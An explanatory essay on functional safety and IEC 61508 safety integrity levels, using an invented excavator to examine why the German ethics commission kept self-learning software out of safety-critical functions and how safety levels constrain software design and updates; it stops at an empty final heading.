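# Safety levels and learning software: why adaptive components are kept out of safety-critical functions

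## Safety functions, safety levels and learning software

Functional safety is the engineering of control and protection systems whose failure can hurt people, such as the circuit that switches off a saw's motor when someone opens the guard. Engineers grade these systems by how dependable they have to be, and the grade limits how they may design, test and later change the software. Machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer, is hard to fit into this scheme, especially when the software keeps learning after delivery. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that such self-learning systems should stay decoupled from safety-critical functions, meaning functions whose failure can directly lead to death, injury or serious damage. Most of the terms needed to judge that restriction are decades older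 than the present interest in AI.

### Hazards, risks and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* takes both definitions from a standard for the process industry. An excavator's swinging arm is a hazard even when nobody is near it, but the risk depends on how often people are near it and how badly the bucket would injure them. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to its own standard, defines safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. This definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

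European product law sets a fixed order for reducing risk, which the German occupational-safety body KAN explains in *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* Designers first try to remove the hazard. Where they cannot, they add protective equipment, and they tell users about any remaining risk. Control systems are mostly used in the second step, where they carry out safety functions. A safety function is an action that a system must take to reach or keep a safe state, such as stopping when a person comes too close. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A steel cage around a robot makes the robot safer but does not add to functional safety, because the cage does not have to do anything.

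Each safety function needs two specifications, which IEC (2005) distinguishes in an explanatory report on the standard. The first describes what the function must do, such as halt all movement within half a second once a person is within three metres. The second describes how likely the function must be to work when needed, which engineers call its safety integrity. A stop function that reacts in a tenth of a second but fails one time in five would meet the first specification but not the second.

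### Random and systematic failure

Safety systems fail in two ways, and engineers deal with each differently. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from "possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, a relay contact welds shut or a sensor corrodes. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can work out a failure rate from data on thousands of similar parts, and a designer can lower the risk by adding a second channel or a self-test.

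A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software. The IEC defines it in Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) as a failure tied "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reproduces a note from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that a systematic failure follows with a probability of 1 when the right conditions occur. Suppose a programmer wrote the excavator's stop function so that it ignores the rear sensor while the machine turns left. Every excavator of that model would have the fault, and neither a new controller nor a second channel running the same program would remove it.

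Conventional software does not wear out, so engineers count all its failures as systematic. They rely on disciplined development rather than a measured wear rate, and they use stricter methods at higher safety levels.

Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Sichere Maschinen mit – oder trotz – künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Safe machines with, or despite, artificial intelligence"), argue that this division no longer holds for most machine learning. A program that learns in operation can fail because it learned a bad strategy, even though nobody programmed it wrongly. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, instead propose treating the errors of a trained model as random and counting them toward the failure rate that the standard allows for hardware. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the definitions, since a trained network usually gives the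 same output for the same input, which makes its errors systematic. The situations that the sensors encounter do vary at random, so an error rate measured on one site may not apply to another. Braband and Schäbe therefore require the training data to represent the conditions of use.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety across industries, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level sets a range of tolerable failure probability and requirements for how developers work. The current edition dates from 2010. The ballot on the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition to appear early in 2027.

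The standard has two tables of targets because some safety functions can go years without being needed, while others are in constant use. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs draws the line at one demand a year. For functions needed less often than that, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, the target is the average probability that the function fails on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | At most one dangerous failure in |
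|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 demands |

For functions that act more often, or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts that rate into years, assuming non-stop running (8,760 hours a year).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years of running per dangerous failure |
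|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

The bands in the second table are 10,000 times smaller than those in the first. This factor is related to the length of a year, which is a little under 10,000 hours. Suppose a dangerous fault arises on average once in a million hours and stays hidden until a yearly test. Averaged over the year, the chance that the system is already broken when a demand arrives is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.4%, which falls in the SIL 2 band for rare demands.

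The figures are easier to understand for a fleet, since no single machine runs for a thousand years. Ten thousand excavators working 2,000 hours a year add up to 20 million hours. If each has a stop that only just meets SIL 2, the owners should expect about twenty dangerous failures a year across the fleet, or about two if the stops perform at the better end of the band. A dangerous failure leaves the stop unable to work, but an injury follows only if somebody walks into the danger area before anyone notices the failure.

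The hourly figures also leave out programming mistakes. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to the machinery standard of that name, lists the same bands up to SIL 3 and applies them to "dangerous random hardware failures". A manufacturer cannot easily fill this gap by running the product and counting failures. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe put the necessary operating experience at 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

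The usual measures of success in machine learning seem too coarse for such targets. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that 99% accuracy is excellent for ordinary AI, but the error rate it implies is several orders of magnitude too high for the most critical systems. A camera system that classifies ten images a second classifies 36,000 an hour, so at 99% accuracy it makes 360 errors an hour. Most of those errors may do no harm, and a person missed in one image may well be detected in the next, so this figure is not directly comparable with a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, but the gap is still enormous.

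Other industries have their own scales. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Machine builders often use the performance level, from a to e, with e the strictest. Aviation uses the design assurance level (DAL), from E to A, with A the strictest.

None of these converts exactly into a SIL. Performance levels come closest because they are also based on dangerous failures per hour, but SIL 1 corresponds to both performance levels b and c, and no performance level matches SIL 4. Engineers usually place ASIL D near SIL 3 by convention, without an official conversion table. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that aviation standards do not use IEC 61508 as their reference.

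### How a function gets its level

An invented excavator serves as the running example. It has three functions that matter here:

- (a) A protective stop. Sensors watch the ground around the machine, and a controller halts all movement when a person comes too near.
- (b) Ordinary hydraulic control, which turns the movement of the joysticks into oil flow and so into movement of the arm, the bucket and the rotating upper body.
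- (c) Operator adaptation. Software adjusts the joystick response, meaning how fast the arm moves for a given push, and the layout of the display to suit the person in the cab.

Function (a) has SIL 2, and (b) and (c) have no SIL. These levels are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to work them out. ISO's draft *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) describes a method for doing so for earth-moving machines. The method's scale is the machine performance level, which also runs from a to e. ISO added the word "machine" to distinguish it from the other scales.

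The analysis begins with the ways a function can go wrong. The function may fail to act, act without a command, or act at the wrong rate or in the wrong direction. The analysts then score three things for each failure.

Severity is rated from S0 to S3. S0 is an injury that needs only first aid, S1 is an injury from which the victim recovers fully, S2 is a permanent loss of working capacity, and S3 is death. The analysts score the worst credible harm, which is the most severe harm that can realistically occur.

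Exposure is a percentage of time, and the analysts calculate it as a product:

E = A × H × P

A is the share of the machine's working time spent on a given task. H is the share of that task during which a failure would create a hazard, and P is the share of that hazardous time during which somebody is within reach. A result below 1% counts as E0, one from 1% to just under 10% as E1, and one of 10% or more as E2.

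ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, a companion part in its final draft of June 2026, gives worked values for a swinging excavator that lifts and places objects in a 211-second cycle. If the tool hits someone while it is less than a metre above the ground, the worst credible injury is S2. Between one and two metres, at head or chest height, it is S3. Above two metres, the tool passes overhead. Over the whole cycle, H is 79% for the S2 zone and 7% for the S3 zone. With traffic on one side of the machine and an occasional co-worker on both sides, P is 14%.

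If the machine does nothing else, A is 100%. Exposure to the crippling injury is then 0.79 × 0.14, or about 11%, which is E2. Exposure to the fatal injury is 0.07 × 0.14, or 0.98%, which ISO rounds up to 1%, so it barely reaches E1. If there is no co-worker on the side without traffic, P drops to 11% and exposure to the crippling injury falls to just under 9%, which is also E1. The scores depend on assumptions about who walks where, even though they look like measurements.

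The third score, controllability, rates how likely the operator is to avert the harm by reacting. Analysts ask whether another control is available, whether the operator would notice the hazard, and whether there is time to react. If the brakes fail, steering around the obstacle is the most controllable option, because it is a natural response and the operator's hands are already on the wheel. Reaching for the parking brake is less controllable. Lowering the bucket to the ground to drag the machine to a halt is less controllable still, because few people would think of it in time. Scores range from C0 (high controllability) to C3 (none).

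A risk graph is a chart used to determine the required safety level from severity, exposure and controllability. For some combinations, ordinary quality management is enough. If a system can fail in several ways, the highest level required for any of them applies. *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, a report for the British safety regulator HSE, describes how to assign SILs to the control functions of machines. The IEC's machinery standard includes the method in an annex.

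For the protective stop, severity is high because the bucket can kill. Exposure is low on a well-run site, where people keep out of the swing radius. Controllability is doubtful, because the stop exists largely to protect people the operator has not seen and so cannot react to. SIL 2 is plausible, though poor site barriers or a large blind spot in the cab could raise the level.

This procedure does not depend on the technology inside the controller. Braband and Schäbe draw the control system as a black box whose safety level follows from the consequences of faulty behaviour, whether it contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network. Machine learning changes how hard it is to show that a system meets its required level, but not the level itself. By the same reasoning, they expect an assistance system to need no SIL if a human can always override it, which is roughly the argument for not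 assigning one to function (c).

On a real excavator, functions (b) and (c) could both need a performance level. ISO lists the swing system and every movement of the digging arm as possible safety control systems, and the companion part gives the joystick as an example of a system that controls the swing. The display half of (c) is the easier case, because ISO's method assigns no performance level even to a warning light, since it does not control the machine. The joystick half is harder, because if the software adapts wrongly, the arm could swing faster than the operator expects. That is movement at an incorrect rate, one of the failure types that analysts have to consider.

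### Frozen, self-learning and switching software

People loosely call three kinds of software "learning" or "adaptive", and the ethics commission's restriction applies to only one of them. Function (c) could contain any of the three.

In the first version, the manufacturer records many operators at work, trains a model on the recordings and installs it. The model then calculates a joystick response from the way the current operator moves the levers, but its internal parameters never change. This is a frozen component, meaning software that is produced by machine learning during development and does not learn in use. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a frozen component with a safety role in a plant that casts aluminium under pressure. A decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions, watches for faults in sensors, network and hardware, and stops the plant when it finds one.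 Because the model is readable and no longer learns, its developers can verify it with recognised methods of software quality management. Readability matters as well as freezing, because a frozen neural network can still have millions of parameters, and Mattiuzzo and colleagues warn that even fixed models can be hard to assess.

The second version does not learn. Engineers write three response curves, such as gentle, normal and fast, and the software picks one according to the operator's key card or a simple rule about recent jerky movements. The machine still adapts to different people, but the engineers knew every setting before delivery and could test each one and the changeovers between them. Conventionally programmed speed control on a driverless transport vehicle works the same way, slowing the vehicle according to rules that its programmers fixed.

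A self-learning system, the third version, keeps changing its own behaviour using data it collects in operation. The excavator might adjust its response curve after every shift, without being limited to a list of curves. Two initially identical machines would then respond differently after a month with different operators, and neither would match the one the manufacturer tested. Mattiuzzo and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a driverless vehicle keeps learning how to adjust its speed to avoid collisions, and they conclude that nobody can assess the risk by proven methods. In the second, a system beside a large machine tool keeps learning to recognise people and sounds a warning when one comes close. Mattiuzzo and colleagues find this system acceptable because it cannot intervene in the machine's control, and the guards and sensors protect workers sufficiently without it.

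Products can mix the three. A frozen model may recognise the operator and then select one of the engineers' curves. A recognition error then leads to the wrong curve, but never to an untested one. Updates make the types harder to tell apart. If a manufacturer gathers data from its excavators, retrains the model at the factory and tests each new version before sending it out, it is supplying a series of frozen components. Without those tests, the machines in the field change with their own data as a self-learning system does, only in monthly steps.

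## The argument of Linz and the German ethics commission

Tilo Linz, a co-founder of the German software-testing company imbus, discusses the ethics commission's restriction in "Testing Autonomous Systems", a chapter in *The Future of Software Quality Assurance* (Goericke, 2020). The chapter is about machines that pursue a goal without human help, such as a robot that fetches a bottle of water from the kitchen or a car that drives its passengers to Hamburg. Only one short section deals with learning, and it consists mostly of quotations.

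Linz mainly predicts that a machine will have to learn from data it collects in normal operation once its tasks and surroundings become complex enough, either to keep improving or to cope with rare situations. Linz then quotes a dissertation by the engineer Philipp Ertle, a trend study by imbus and the ethics commission's report. Linz does not comment on how the three quotations fit together, so readers have to work out the argument themselves.

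### How learning changes a tested machine

Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, considers service robots that work around people. The behaviour of a conventional robot follows from its design, and safety engineers mainly have to worry about faults that make it depart from that design, such as a worn joint. A robot that learns can depart from its design with nothing broken, because its behaviour also depends on what it has picked up since delivery. The essential consequence, in Ertle's view, is that the system "differs from its initially designed version". (This sentence is garbled in Linz's chapter, where a page heading from the dissertation has replaced the word "essential".)

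The imbus study also raises the problem of how to test whether a system is learning the right thing and forgetting what is wrong or out of date. An ordinary test compares the machine's output with a correct output specified in advance. Suppose the excavator's software infers from a week of brisk work that the operator wants a faster swing. A tester can confirm that the swing has become faster, but no specification records whether this operator wanted that or was only hurrying to finish before the rain.

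Ertle calls learning capabilities "basically questionable" from the point of view of safety and at first does not support them, but adds that learning can help with hazards that remain after the design work. A robot that cannot learn tends to end up in the same dangerous situation whenever the same conditions return. Ertle therefore proposes building knowledge of hazards into the robot and letting it adapt within safe boundaries, rather than banning learning.

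Ertle also separates three questions that people tend to conflate when they talk about "learning": whether the robot learns during development or in use, whether experts or unqualified users teach it, and whether it practises in a simulation, a laboratory or somebody's home. A robot can do harm while it learns if a child teaches it in a real kitchen, but not if an expert trains it in a simulator.

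### The commission's rule and its conditions

The restriction comes from BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed. A former constitutional judge chaired its fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the country's largest automobile club and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They presented the report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Henning Kagermann, then president of acatech, the German academy of engineering, led the working group on responsibility for software and infrastructure. Section 11 of the report, which contains the passage on self-learning, covers the same subject.

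In section 11.3, the commission distinguishes frozen components, which it calls "learning systems", from self-learning systems. It worries that with self-learning systems, the knowledge stored in individual vehicles would diverge the longer they ran. It asks where such systems could receive a licence and who would be accountable for them.

The BMVI report says the law should require manufacturers to decouple self-learning systems from safety-critical functions "as long as there is not sufficient certainty" that these systems can judge situations correctly or comply with safety requirements. Given the state of the art at the time, the commission could conceive of self-learning systems only in functions not directly relevant to safety, and it suggested adaptation to a driver's personal style as a possible use.

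The restriction is temporary, but the commission does not specify when it ends. It sets no threshold or test for "sufficient certainty" and names no body to decide whether it has been reached. Elsewhere in section 11, it requires automated driving functions to be statistically safer than human drivers but leaves open how much safer and which methods would give reliable confidence. The commission also does not explain in section 11.3 what a manufacturer would have to do to decouple a component. A separate computer might be enough, or the learning software might have to be unable to influence the vehicle's movement at all.

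Rule 18, one of the report's twenty ethical rules, is more permissive. Learning and self-learning systems may be ethically allowed if, and to the extent that, they make driving safer. Manufacturers must not deploy self-learning systems unless these meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to vehicle control and do not undermine the commission's other rules. This wording does not bar a self-learning system from controlling the steering or brakes once it meets the requirements. Section 11.3 adds the judgement that in 2017 it was not certain enough that any such system met them.

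The two passages are not fully consistent. Taken literally, rule 18 would exclude a seat heater that learns its owner's preferences, because it makes nobody safer, while section 11.3 would allow it, because it does not directly affect safety. The commission may have had indirect gains in mind, such as fewer misunderstandings when a display suits the driver. But it also lists the adaptation of vehicle dynamics to drivers among the self-learning systems already in use, which is harder to explain. Vehicle dynamics include how a car responds to the wheel and the pedals, so calling their adaptation "not directly" safety-relevant requires a narrow reading of "directly".

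The German federal government adopted the requirement without the interim prohibition. In the action plan that accompanied the report to parliament in August 2017, it demanded that self-learning systems reliably meet high safety requirements, including protection against tampering, in functions relevant to vehicle control (Bundesregierung, 2017). The plan does not mention decoupling.

### The argument in steps

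Put together, the quotations support an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should entrust a safety-critical function to a system without sufficient certainty that the system meets the safety requirements.
2. Engineers gain this certainty by examining a particular version of the system before release.
3. A self-learning system changes in use, so the version in operation is no longer the version that the engineers examined.
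4. At present, no method gives sufficient certainty about the versions that learning will produce.
5. Therefore, for the time being, self-learning systems should neither perform safety-critical functions nor be able to interfere with them.

The demand for certainty and the judgement about present methods come from the commission, and the point that the machine changes comes from Ertle. None of the three quotations states the second premise, but the argument needs it, because a change in the machine matters only if the evidence was specific to the machine before it changed.

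Learning changes a system by definition, but the change may be tiny. An excavator might learn a single number, the speed of the arm for a given push of the joystick, and be able to move it only between 90% and 110% of the factory setting. After a month it would differ from the version that left the factory, but its engineers could have tested the slowest setting, the fastest and as many as they liked in between. The second premise fails for this excavator, because the evidence covers the whole range of versions it could become instead of just one. That premise is much more plausible for a neural network that can adjust millions of parameters.

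Most of the dispute therefore concerns the claim that no method gives sufficient certainty about later versions. That claim depends on the tools available at the time. The commission tied it to 2017, and in 2020 Linz repeated the phrase about the state of the art without saying whether anything had changed. A convincing method for one kind of learning would lift the restriction for that kind only.

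A stronger claim is that learning systems should stay out of safety-critical roles for the foreseeable future. It does not follow from the five steps above, and it needs a further premise:

6. Methods of assurance will improve too slowly to provide the missing certainty within the foreseeable future.

Linz's section on learning contains neither this premise nor the stronger claim. If anything, the prediction that complex autonomous systems will have to learn in operation suggests the opposite. The commission does not argue for slow progress either. In an earlier section of the BMVI report, it describes AI development as extremely dynamic and non-linear, and expects its own view of the future to be too limited rather than too far-reaching.

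The slow pace of standards, such as the roughly seventeen years between editions of IEC 61508, is weak support for the stronger claim, because engineers may have a sound technique years before a standard includes it. Showing why the evidence is hard to obtain would support the claim better, for instance that a machine which keeps changing never accumulates enough operating hours in any one version.

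### The mower, the car and the hot stove

The restriction depends on a designer being able to keep learning software separate from safety-critical functions. Linz gives reasons to doubt this a few pages before quoting the restriction.

A robotic lawn mower is the easy case, because decoupling its learning software from its safety functions sacrifices almost nothing. A signal wire marks the edge of the lawn, and the mower moves slowly and with little force, so it can detect obstacles by touching them. A housing covers the blades, and sensors detect when somebody lifts the mower or something jams the cutter. If the manufacturer adds software that learns the most efficient mowing pattern, a badly learned pattern leaves strips of long grass, but the wire, the housing and the sensors still work. The housing is protective equipment, the second step in the order of measures that KAN describes, and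 it works wherever the mower goes.

A fully autonomous car has no equivalent of the blade housing. It moves fast among many other road users, obstacles can appear in front of it at any time, and Linz counts evading them as part of normal operation. The same decisions about when to brake and how much room to leave a cyclist get the passengers to their destination and keep the cyclist safe. If the driving software learns in use, a safety-critical function is therefore learning in use. A manufacturer could comply with the restriction only by preventing the driving software from learning in use and limiting self-learning to functions such as music selection.

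A separate emergency stop would not solve the problem. Many conventional machines are fail-safe, meaning that they become safe when they switch off. Linz points out that a car that stopped in the middle of the road after a sensor failure would increase the danger. It should pull over, park and call the breakdown service, as a human driver would. To do that, it has to detect the road, plan a path and steer, so the emergency function needs much of the ability to drive.

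Linz quotes at length Ertle's example of the hot stove, in which someone tells a service robot to take the dishes to the kitchen sink. The robot identifies the flat ceramic stove top as a good surface near the sink and puts the dishes there. If a cooking plate is still hot and the dishes include a plastic salad bowl, the bowl can give off toxic fumes or start a fire. An obstacle detector would not have helped, because the robot followed its instruction and bumped into nothing. To prevent the fire, a safety function would have to recognise the stove and the plastic, and it would need the information that heat ignites plastic. A robot also needs much of this to put dishes away sensibly.

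Linz concludes that a machine can recognise some dangers only if it has a certain "understanding" of cause and effect. In highly autonomous systems, the intended function and the safety functions are therefore "two sides of the same coin", so developers cannot implement them separately.

Linz expects machines with complex tasks in complex surroundings to need self-learning, but these are also the machines in which safety and function are hardest to separate. For these machines, the restriction amounts to a ban on self-learning for as long as certainty is missing. The chapter does not contradict itself, because the ban is temporary. But it follows, though Linz does not say so, that if these machines cannot do their work without self-learning, nobody may license them until methods of assurance improve.

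The excavator from the running example is closer to the mower than to the car. An operator decides where to dig, and the protective stop only has to detect a person and halt the machine, which normally leaves it in a safe state. If there is no operator in the cab and the software plans the digging among workers on foot, the excavator becomes much more like the car.

### Replies open to a defender

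A defender of the restriction can accept the ban. The commission would license automated driving only if it does less harm than human driving, and a manufacturer cannot show this without being able to show what a car will have learned by next year. A self-learning car might still be safer than a frozen one without anyone being able to prove it, and people would then die in accidents that the safer car would have avoided. This objection is serious, but a self-learning car may also have learned a dangerous habit that nobody notices until the wrong situation arises, and each car in the fleet may have learned a different one. As long as nobody can tell the safer cars from the dangerous ones, keeping the version that engineers have examined seems more reasonable.

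Another reply is that Linz overstates the case. The stove shows that a safety function may need to recognise objects and predict consequences. It does not show that the component which learns the task must also be the one that does this. Ertle's own experiments come close to a counterexample. A small wheeled robot drove across a grid of 15 by 10 squares, on which boxes represented objects such as a cooking plate, a power plug and a person. Ertle wrote the hazard rules in advance and stored them apart from the route planner. About once a second, the planner looked for a route that balanced distance against risk, and it could not enter a position with a risk of 0.1 or more. For a flammable liquid near a hot plate, the settings give

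risk = 0.7 × (1.1429 − 0.143 × d)

where 0.7 is the severity, the bracket is the probability and d is the distance in squares. One square away, the risk is 0.7. It falls to the limit at about seven squares, so a robot carrying cleaning solvent had to keep roughly that far from the plate. The numbers are settings for a demonstration, and nobody should read them as accident rates. But the arrangement shows that a designer could let the planner learn better routes while the hazard rules stayed fixed.

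The separation is incomplete because the planner and the hazard rules rely on the same perception. In one of Ertle's simulations, the robot carries a watering can towards a stove. The object recogniser assigns a probability of 97% to two types of watering can, 2% to a petrol can and 1% to something unknown. The rule about flammable liquids is useful only if the recogniser gets such cases right. If the recogniser kept learning in use, it could gradually make the rule ineffective, even though the rule itself hadn't changed. Anyone defending the separation therefore has to freeze perception as well, or give the hazard rules their own sensors and recognition software. In a car, the second option would mean building much of the driving system twice.

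A defender can also question whether machines need to learn while operating. The commission wants manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving vehicles after delivery, and it proposes a central catalogue of dangerous situations that grows with real cases in which a vehicle misread its surroundings. Engineers can use these cases to retrain the software, test the new version and send it to every car, so that each car benefits from the experience of the whole fleet but runs only software that somebody has examined. Ertle describes a similar process for robots, in which safety engineers add new hazards to the stored knowledge and then release an update.

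This seems the best of the replies for cars, because it meets most of the need that Linz describes without requiring a boundary within the driving task. Its weakness is delay, since every car in the fleet can repeat the same mistake between the first encounter with a new hazard and the next update. Ertle warned of the same problem in robots that cannot learn. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the manufacturer can test a new version and whether the hazard is common enough for someone to report it before it causes a death.

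## How a safety level limits the choice of design

The safety level of a function largely determines how fast a manufacturer can test and release a new version of its software. The level also restricts which programming languages, program structures and tests developers may choose. IEC 61508 sets these restrictions through tables of methods, because nobody can measure the failure rate of new software accurately enough before the machine goes on sale.

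### Why the standard prescribes methods

Because the failures of conventional software are systematic, how often a program fails depends on how often the situations that trigger its faults arise, and no handbook lists that for a program somebody has just written. Counting failures in operation takes a very large number of runs. If a program fails with probability p per run, the chance of n faultless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). A tester who wants confidence C that the true failure rate is below p needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

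n = ln(1 / (1 − C)) / p

The part of IEC (2000) that describes individual techniques gives two figures that fit this formula. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 runs takes 300 runs, and showing with 99.9% confidence that it is below one in 100,000 takes 690,000 runs.

For an excavator stop that only just meets SIL 3, with one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the formula gives about 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need eighteen months to accumulate them. During that time, people would be relying on the stop without the evidence, and any change to the software would cast doubt on the hours already counted.

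The standard accepts operating experience as evidence for existing software, under the name "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, lists what a developer has to show, including auditable counts of the copies in use, complete version records, and an estimate of the faults that users never reported. IEC warns that such experience is rarely enough on its own. New software has no operating experience, so assessors have to look at how the developers made it.

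### The grades in the tables

Part 3 of the standard covers software. Its Annex A lists techniques for each stage of development, from writing the requirements to modifying the finished program, and gives each technique a grade for each SIL. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, defines four grades:

- Highly recommended (HR): a developer who leaves the technique out has to explain why during safety planning and agree this with the assessor.
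- Recommended (R): a weaker recommendation than HR.
- No recommendation (–): the standard takes no position for or against the technique.
- Not recommended (NR): a developer who uses the technique has to explain why during safety planning and agree this with the assessor.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed programming language | HR | HR | HR | HR |
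| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Defensive programming | – | R | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods for the architecture | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for the architecture | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

Defensive programming means writing code that checks its own data for implausible values. Semi-formal methods are diagrams with fixed meanings, and formal methods are mathematical notations that developers can use to prove properties of a design.

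A developer has some freedom within the tables. Where techniques are listed as alternatives, one is enough. The 61508 Association also accepts methods outside its guidance if they meet the spirit of the standard and the assessor finds them appropriate for the level. A developer can even use a technique marked NR if the explanation for it is good enough.

As the level rises, the explanation has to convince a more independent assessor. At SIL 1, someone who did not work on the software can assess it. At SIL 3, the assessor should come from a separate department or organisation, and at SIL 4 from a separate organisation. The same technique also has to meet stricter criteria at higher levels. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, testers may rely largely on their own judgement about what to test. At SIL 3, they should use objective criteria where these exist, such as testing a measured share of the code. SIL 4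 calls for the most rigorous form of the technique available, which may be a mathematical proof.

### The excavator's stop at three levels

Suppose the excavator's protective stop were given either no safety level, SIL 1 or SIL 3. With no level, it could only supplement a fence that already keeps people away from the machine. At SIL 1 or SIL 3, people's safety would depend on the stop, and the tolerable failure rate at SIL 3 is a hundred times lower than at SIL 1. The table combines IEC's grades with The 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for assessors. It shows what developers would have to do unless they agreed otherwise with the assessor.

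| | No level | SIL 1 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Free choice | Strongly typed; a safer subset if it is C | Strongly typed and limited to a safer subset |
| Memory and control flow | Free choice | No restriction on pointers or recursion | Few pointers, interrupts or recursive calls; memory reserved in advance |
| Structure | Free choice | Small modules with defined interfaces | Also fault detection, defensive programming and a semi-formal architecture |
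| Tests | Free choice | Tests against the specification; every entry point of each module | Also every statement and branch, boundary values, timing and interfaces |
| After a change | Free choice | Impact analysis; recheck the changed module | Also recheck affected modules and validate the whole system again |
| Assessor | None | Independent person | Independent department or organisation |

If the system had no safety level, the developers could train a neural network on photographs of building sites, write the rest of the software in any programming language and release a new version every night. At SIL 3, they would probably prefer a distance sensor and a short program that compares the measured distance with a limit.

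The restrictions on language and memory keep programs checkable. A strongly typed language rejects programs that confuse kinds of data, for instance by treating text as a number. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a wrong address can make a program overwrite unrelated data. In recursion, a routine calls itself, and IEC asks for a clear rule that makes the number of nested calls predictable.

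Each stricter coverage criterion adds a test of the rule that the excavator must stop if a person is within three metres or the sensor reports a fault. One test, with a person at two metres, covers every statement because it runs the stop command. Covering both branches takes a second test, with nobody near and a healthy sensor, in which the machine keeps working. The excavator could pass both tests even if the fault signal were disconnected. At SIL 4, testers also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. This requires a third test, with nobody near and a faulty sensor, which would reveal the disconnected signal.

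Such measures show little about a neural network. Its program is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph can run almost every line, whether or not the network recognises the person in it. The network's behaviour depends on its learned parameters, which covering every line of code does not test. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, expect a neural network to meet the software requirements of a SIL easily, because the program only has to implement a relatively simple formula. They want the probability of wrong decisions to be dealt with in a separate part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. They also limit their discussion to frozen components, because they consider self-learning systems far more complicated.

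### Why every change starts a new round of checks

A small edit to a program can have effects far from the edited line. Suppose the manufacturer changes one number to raise the stop distance from three metres to four. The sensor may be unreliable beyond three and a half metres. The larger zone may include the steps to the cab, so that the machine stops whenever the operator's colleague climbs up. Another module may use the same number to decide when the machine can restart. The manufacturer cannot rule out these problems from the old test results, which came from the three-metre version.

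Under The 61508 Association's checklist, a change to released software begins with a written request that states the reasons, the scope and the hazards the change could affect. An impact analysis then identifies the affected software and documents, and the development phase to which work must return. If the larger stop distance changes the safety requirements, the developers have to go back to the requirements and work forward from there. Somebody has to authorise the change, and the developers have to record it and check the result.

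The full modification procedure applies even to changes that don't alter the program text. A compiler, which translates a program into machine code, can optimise that code for speed or size. Changing the optimisation setting counts as a significant modification because the machine may then run different instructions.

The amount of rechecking after a change depends on the safety level. At every SIL, IEC highly recommends an impact analysis and a recheck of the changed module. From SIL 2 up, it also highly recommends rechecking other affected modules. It makes no recommendation on revalidating the complete system at SIL 1, but highly recommends it from SIL 3 up. Frequent updates therefore take much more work at SIL 3 than at SIL 1, which makes it harder to shorten the delay between discovering a hazard and correcting it.

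Adjusting a setting is different from modifying the software. The checklist allows requirements to specify a permitted range for each parameter and the authorised combinations of parameters. It also calls for protection against out-of-range values and unauthorised changes. If the engineers have verified the stop for every distance from three to five metres, a site manager should be able to choose four without new checks.

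An excavator that learns one joystick value within tested limits is adjusting a setting, although the manufacturer would have to justify letting software choose the value. A self-learning system with no verified range is modifying itself without a request, an impact analysis or an authorisation.

### The row on artificial intelligence

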